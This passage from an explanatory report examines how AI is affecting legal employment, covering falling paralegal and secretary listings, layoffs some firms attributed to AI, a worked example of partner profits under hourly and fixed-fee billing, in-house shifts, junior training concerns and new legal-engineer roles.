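| All vacancies, from official statistics | −7.1% | |

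The 61% fall is measured from August 2023 and comes from only one of the three websites, Adzuna. Without a matching figure for the whole job market over the same period, it doesn't show how much of the fall was specific to law. The comparison for the past year is better because all three websites show a similar decline.

Listings also measure openings rather than the number of people employed. They fall when employers cut posts, but also when workers stay where they are or when recruiters advertise elsewhere. GenieAI compares the fall in paralegal listings with the number of practicing solicitors in England and Wales, which rose 3.1% in a year to a record 176,440. The number of paralegals at work could be steady while listings fall, and a law firm could employ more solicitors while advertising for fewer.

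If paralegal listings on Adzuna fell 21% in the past year, like those on the other sites, they had already halved by mid-2025, and most of the fall came before firms had tools that could carry out a task from start to finish. Listings for legal secretaries fell only about 6% before mid-2025 and 37% in the year after. Although the decline in paralegal listings made headlines, the decline in secretary listings fits the spread of AI better.

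### Layoffs that firms attributed to AI

Some firms have named AI when they cut staff. Other firms cut jobs at about the same time for different reasons.

| Firm | Who lost jobs | Stated or reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| Freshfields, 2025 | Paralegals at its support center in Manchester | AI |
| Clifford Chance, 2025 | About 50 UK business staff, a tenth of the total | AI, among other reasons |
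| Baker McKenzie, 2026 | Research, marketing and secretarial staff in several countries | A review of how the firm works, including its use of AI |
| McDermott, 2026 | Associates who came from Schulte, a firm it had merged with | A decision about where to invest, a year after the merger |
| Weil, Gotshal & Manges, 2026 | 888 employees in New York and 107 in California | The firm's dissolution |

The first three come from Global Legal Post's *Baker McKenzie cites AI as it prepares to cut business services roles*. Baker McKenzie's cuts are by far the largest of them, at roughly 600 jobs according to Legal Cheek and roughly 700 according to Above the Law's *Baker McKenzie Blamed AI For Massive Layoff*.

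Baker McKenzie had a reason other than AI to cut these jobs. Non-lawyers made up 62.1% of its workforce of more than 12,000 in 2024, against an average of 48.5% at the 100 highest-earning US firms, according to ABA Journal's *Could BigLaw blame AI for staffing cuts?*. To reach that average with the same number of lawyers, it would have to cut about 3,000 people. Cat Casey of Masters AI, which organizes technology conferences, called AI "a very convenient boogeyman to blame" for layoffs. A firm that says it is using AI also sounds better to clients than one that says it let its costs grow, so a firm's own account is weak evidence of the cause. But AI does help with secretarial work and research, and it may have determined how many jobs the firm cut.

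Weil's layoffs are larger than the AI-related cuts at any of the three firms, but AI isn't among the reported causes. Its leaders announced in late October that they would dissolve the firm, after a string of partners left and merger talks with Willkie Farr & Gallagher failed, as Li (2026) reports in *Weil Gotshal gives notice of intent to lay off nearly 1K employees*. By early December, hundreds of its lawyers had found new jobs, many at competing firms. The clients' work moved with them, so most of those jobs changed employer instead of disappearing, but support staff can't usually bring clients to a new firm.

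Tribe reports in *McDermott Trims Schulte Associate Ranks One Year After Merger* that Schulte's managers had told the associates there would be no layoffs before 2027 unless a panel of Schulte partners approved.

In this small group, the firms that cited AI dismissed paralegals and support staff, while the cuts that reached associates had other causes. This fits the argument about bundled tasks, since bundling should protect lawyers better than the people who work for them. The pattern may also arise because a firm can quietly reduce its number of associates by recruiting a smaller class, but has to announce large staff cuts.

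### How partners earn from associates' hours

Most firms bill associates' time at several times what the associates cost. The difference goes to the partners, and a firm earns more of it when it has more associates per partner, a ratio lawyers call leverage. Under hourly billing, faster drafting can therefore reduce a firm's income.

In a hypothetical group of ten associates, each bills 1,900 hours a year at $600 and costs the firm $500,000 in salary, office space and support. AI then cuts the time for each matter by 20%, after counting the time spent checking its output.

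| Situation | Associates | Hours worked | Revenue | Left for partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 19,000 | $11.40 million | $6.40 million |
| Hourly billing, same work | 10 | 15,200 | $9.12 million | $4.12 million |
| Hourly billing, same work, two associates leave | 8 | 15,200 | $9.12 million | $5.12 million |
| Hourly billing, 25% more work | 10 | 19,000 | $11.40 million | $6.40 million |
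| Fixed fees at the old price, two associates leave | 8 | 15,200 | $11.40 million | $7.40 million |
| Fixed fees with a 10% discount, two associates leave | 8 | 15,200 | $10.26 million | $6.26 million |

With hourly billing and no new work, the partners lose 36% of their income from the group. Dismissing two associates recovers less than half of the loss. They are better off finding 25% more work, or raising the hourly rate to $750 so that the client pays what it paid before.

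Fixed fees reverse the incentive, because when the client pays a set price for a contract, every hour saved adds to profit. The partners gain $1 million by doing the same work with two fewer associates, and a discount of about 9% would pass that whole gain to the client. Clients dislike hourly billing, but it gives partners a reason to keep associates busy, so a quick move to fixed fees could eliminate more junior jobs than the software alone would.

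The example leaves out the cost of the software and assumes that the firm can't fill the spare time. A firm that is turning work away would gain from AI under either system.

### Fees, discounts and work that moves in-house

Many firms have had plenty of work. According to Brown's summary of the Thomson Reuters Institute's 2026 report, the 184 US firms it covers increased their headcount by nearly 3% in 2025 and spent 8.2% more on salaries. The report attributes the demand to trade wars, new regulation and international tension. Large firms have also raised their rates, especially for private equity deals, and so far have had little need to choose among the unpleasant options in the table.

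In a 2025 survey by the Association of Corporate Counsel, which represents in-house lawyers, 59% of companies said they had seen no clear savings from outside firms that use AI. LawFuel's *Ropes & Gray Gives Juniors 400 Hours to Learn AI* (2026) reports that 70% of in-house lawyers expect their outside firms to become more productive through AI, but only 6% think most of their firms have done so.

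Lawyers who bill by the hour aren't allowed to charge for time that AI saved them, so the savings should reach their clients as lower bills. They haven't, possibly because checking the AI's output uses up most of the time saved, as it can with court filings. Firms may also be spending the time on more thorough work, or may have raised their rates enough to cancel the saving. The surveys can't distinguish between these explanations, and only the first would mean that AI has had little effect on the work.

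Some clients are moving work to cheaper firms or in-house. Between July and December 2025, according to a Reuters report that Brown cites, clients turned to cheaper midsize firms over twice as often as to the 100 largest firms by revenue. In January 2026, AT&T set up an in-house unit of about 38 people, built around AI. It has moved thousands of hours of law firm work to the unit and plans to cut the number of national firms it uses from about 30 to 18–20. Every 1,900 hours it moves is roughly a year's full-time work for one associate. Some of these jobs reappear inside companies, where hiring has also been strong, but an in-house team has no reason to record more hours than a task needs.

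### How juniors learn if AI writes the first draft

Routine work has always both brought in fees and trained beginners, the law professor Nik Guggenberger told Axios (*AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline*, 2026). In the sale of a bakery, for example, an associate might read 300 supply contracts to find the few that a hotel group or another customer could cancel. After the first hundred, the associate knows what a normal cancellation clause looks like and notices unusual ones. An associate who receives a list of twelve contracts flagged by AI finishes faster, but may not recognize a thirteenth that AI missed.

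The ability to judge contracts matters more when associates check the AI's work. Firms that automate routine work could end up with lawyers who supervise the AI but can't tell when it is wrong. The Minnesota trial found no such loss of skill within a few hours, but learning to judge contracts takes years.

Each firm also has a reason to leave the training to others. After a firm spends two years training an associate, a competitor may hire the associate away for more money and get a trained lawyer without paying for the training. Hiring laterals therefore makes sense for any one firm, but it doesn't increase the total number of trained associates. Firms will be able to hire laterals in 2030 only if some firms hire and train graduates now.

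Ropes & Gray, a large Boston firm, pays for part of the training itself. Its first-year associates may spend about 20% of their yearly target of 1,900 hours, or about 380 hours, learning and experimenting with AI. These hours count toward the target, but the firm doesn't bill clients for them. At the invented rate of $600 an hour, the firm would forgo up to $228,000 in billing per associate, roughly the $225,000 starting salary common at the largest firms. The firm has extended the program to junior lawyers in Europe. It also held a competition in which 25 teams of summer and first-year associates built AI tools for the firm's own work. The program and competition teach them to use and build the tools, but it is less clear whether they also learn to recognize an unusual cancellation clause.

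### Legal engineers and other technical jobs

AI has also created jobs in law. A legal engineer turns a legal task into instructions, tests and software that AI can follow, such as the playbooks that companies use to review contracts. *The rise of the legal engineer* (Krajelis, 2026) describes Jana Elmore, who joined the AI company Legora after ten years in litigation. In the first half of 2026, 46 lawyers left the 200 highest-earning US firms for AI companies, 15 of them to become legal engineers. Law firms want people with these skills too. Cooley was recruiting for 14 technology jobs at its new AI subsidiary in September 2026, according to LawFuel's *BigLaw Is Hiring Engineers While Cutting Junior Lawyers* (2026), and Covington, Cravath, Kirkland & Ellis and Latham & Watkins were also hiring technologists.

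These numbers are small compared with the drop in hiring at the largest firms, which took 540 fewer graduates from one class. The jobs also suit people who already know how legal work is done or can write software, and new graduates usually can do neither. Tiffany Tucker, a dean at the University of Houston Law Center, is more hopeful, however, and told Axios that students who are good with AI are becoming more attractive to employers. Those skills help a student compete for a job but don't increase the number of jobs.

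### Growing demand or a delayed effect

The figures may mean that demand for legal work is absorbing whatever time AI saves. Total employment is at a record, and firms are adding staff. In the law school class of 2025, 92.8% of graduates had jobs, the second-highest rate on record, and 84.6% had jobs that require a law license, the highest rate ever.

But the growth isn't good evidence that cheaper legal work attracts new clients, the mechanism BLS relies on in its forecasts. Rates went up, and most companies saw no savings. Demand grew because trade wars and new regulation gave companies more legal problems, which would probably have happened without AI. This demand could also have offset a fall in the hours each matter takes. If AI had saved 5% of hours and firms still increased their headcount by 3%, they would have needed about 8% more work, but the employment total would show only the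 net effect.

The other reading is that AI does affect legal employment, but with a delay and starting with people entering the profession. The smaller summer classes, the dismissed support staff and the fall in listings for legal secretaries all fit this reading. So do the concerns of Gray, NALP's executive director, who asks whether the fall in hiring is a correction after several unusually good years or the start of a lasting change driven partly by AI. She also notes that graduate jobs in business are at their lowest level in 35 years. Most of the evidence against this reading concerns timing. Firms preferred lateral hires years before ChatGPT, and they chose the class of 2025 before AI was much use to them.

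The absorption reading fits the evidence through 2025 better, but it is too early to test the delayed reading with graduate data. Firms recruited most of the class of 2028 in the first half of 2026, and it was the first class they chose with the current kind of AI agents available. If NALP keeps to its schedule, it will publish that class's results in summer 2029 and its figures on summer programs sooner. By then, more students may be competing for places, since law school applications rose 18% in 2025 and nearly 12% more in 2026.

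A fall in demand could show sooner how many associates firms need when AI writes the first drafts. The Thomson Reuters report warns that firms are spending as if today's revenue were permanent. When companies have fewer deals and disputes, firms will have to cut costs, and partners will have less work to keep associates busy.
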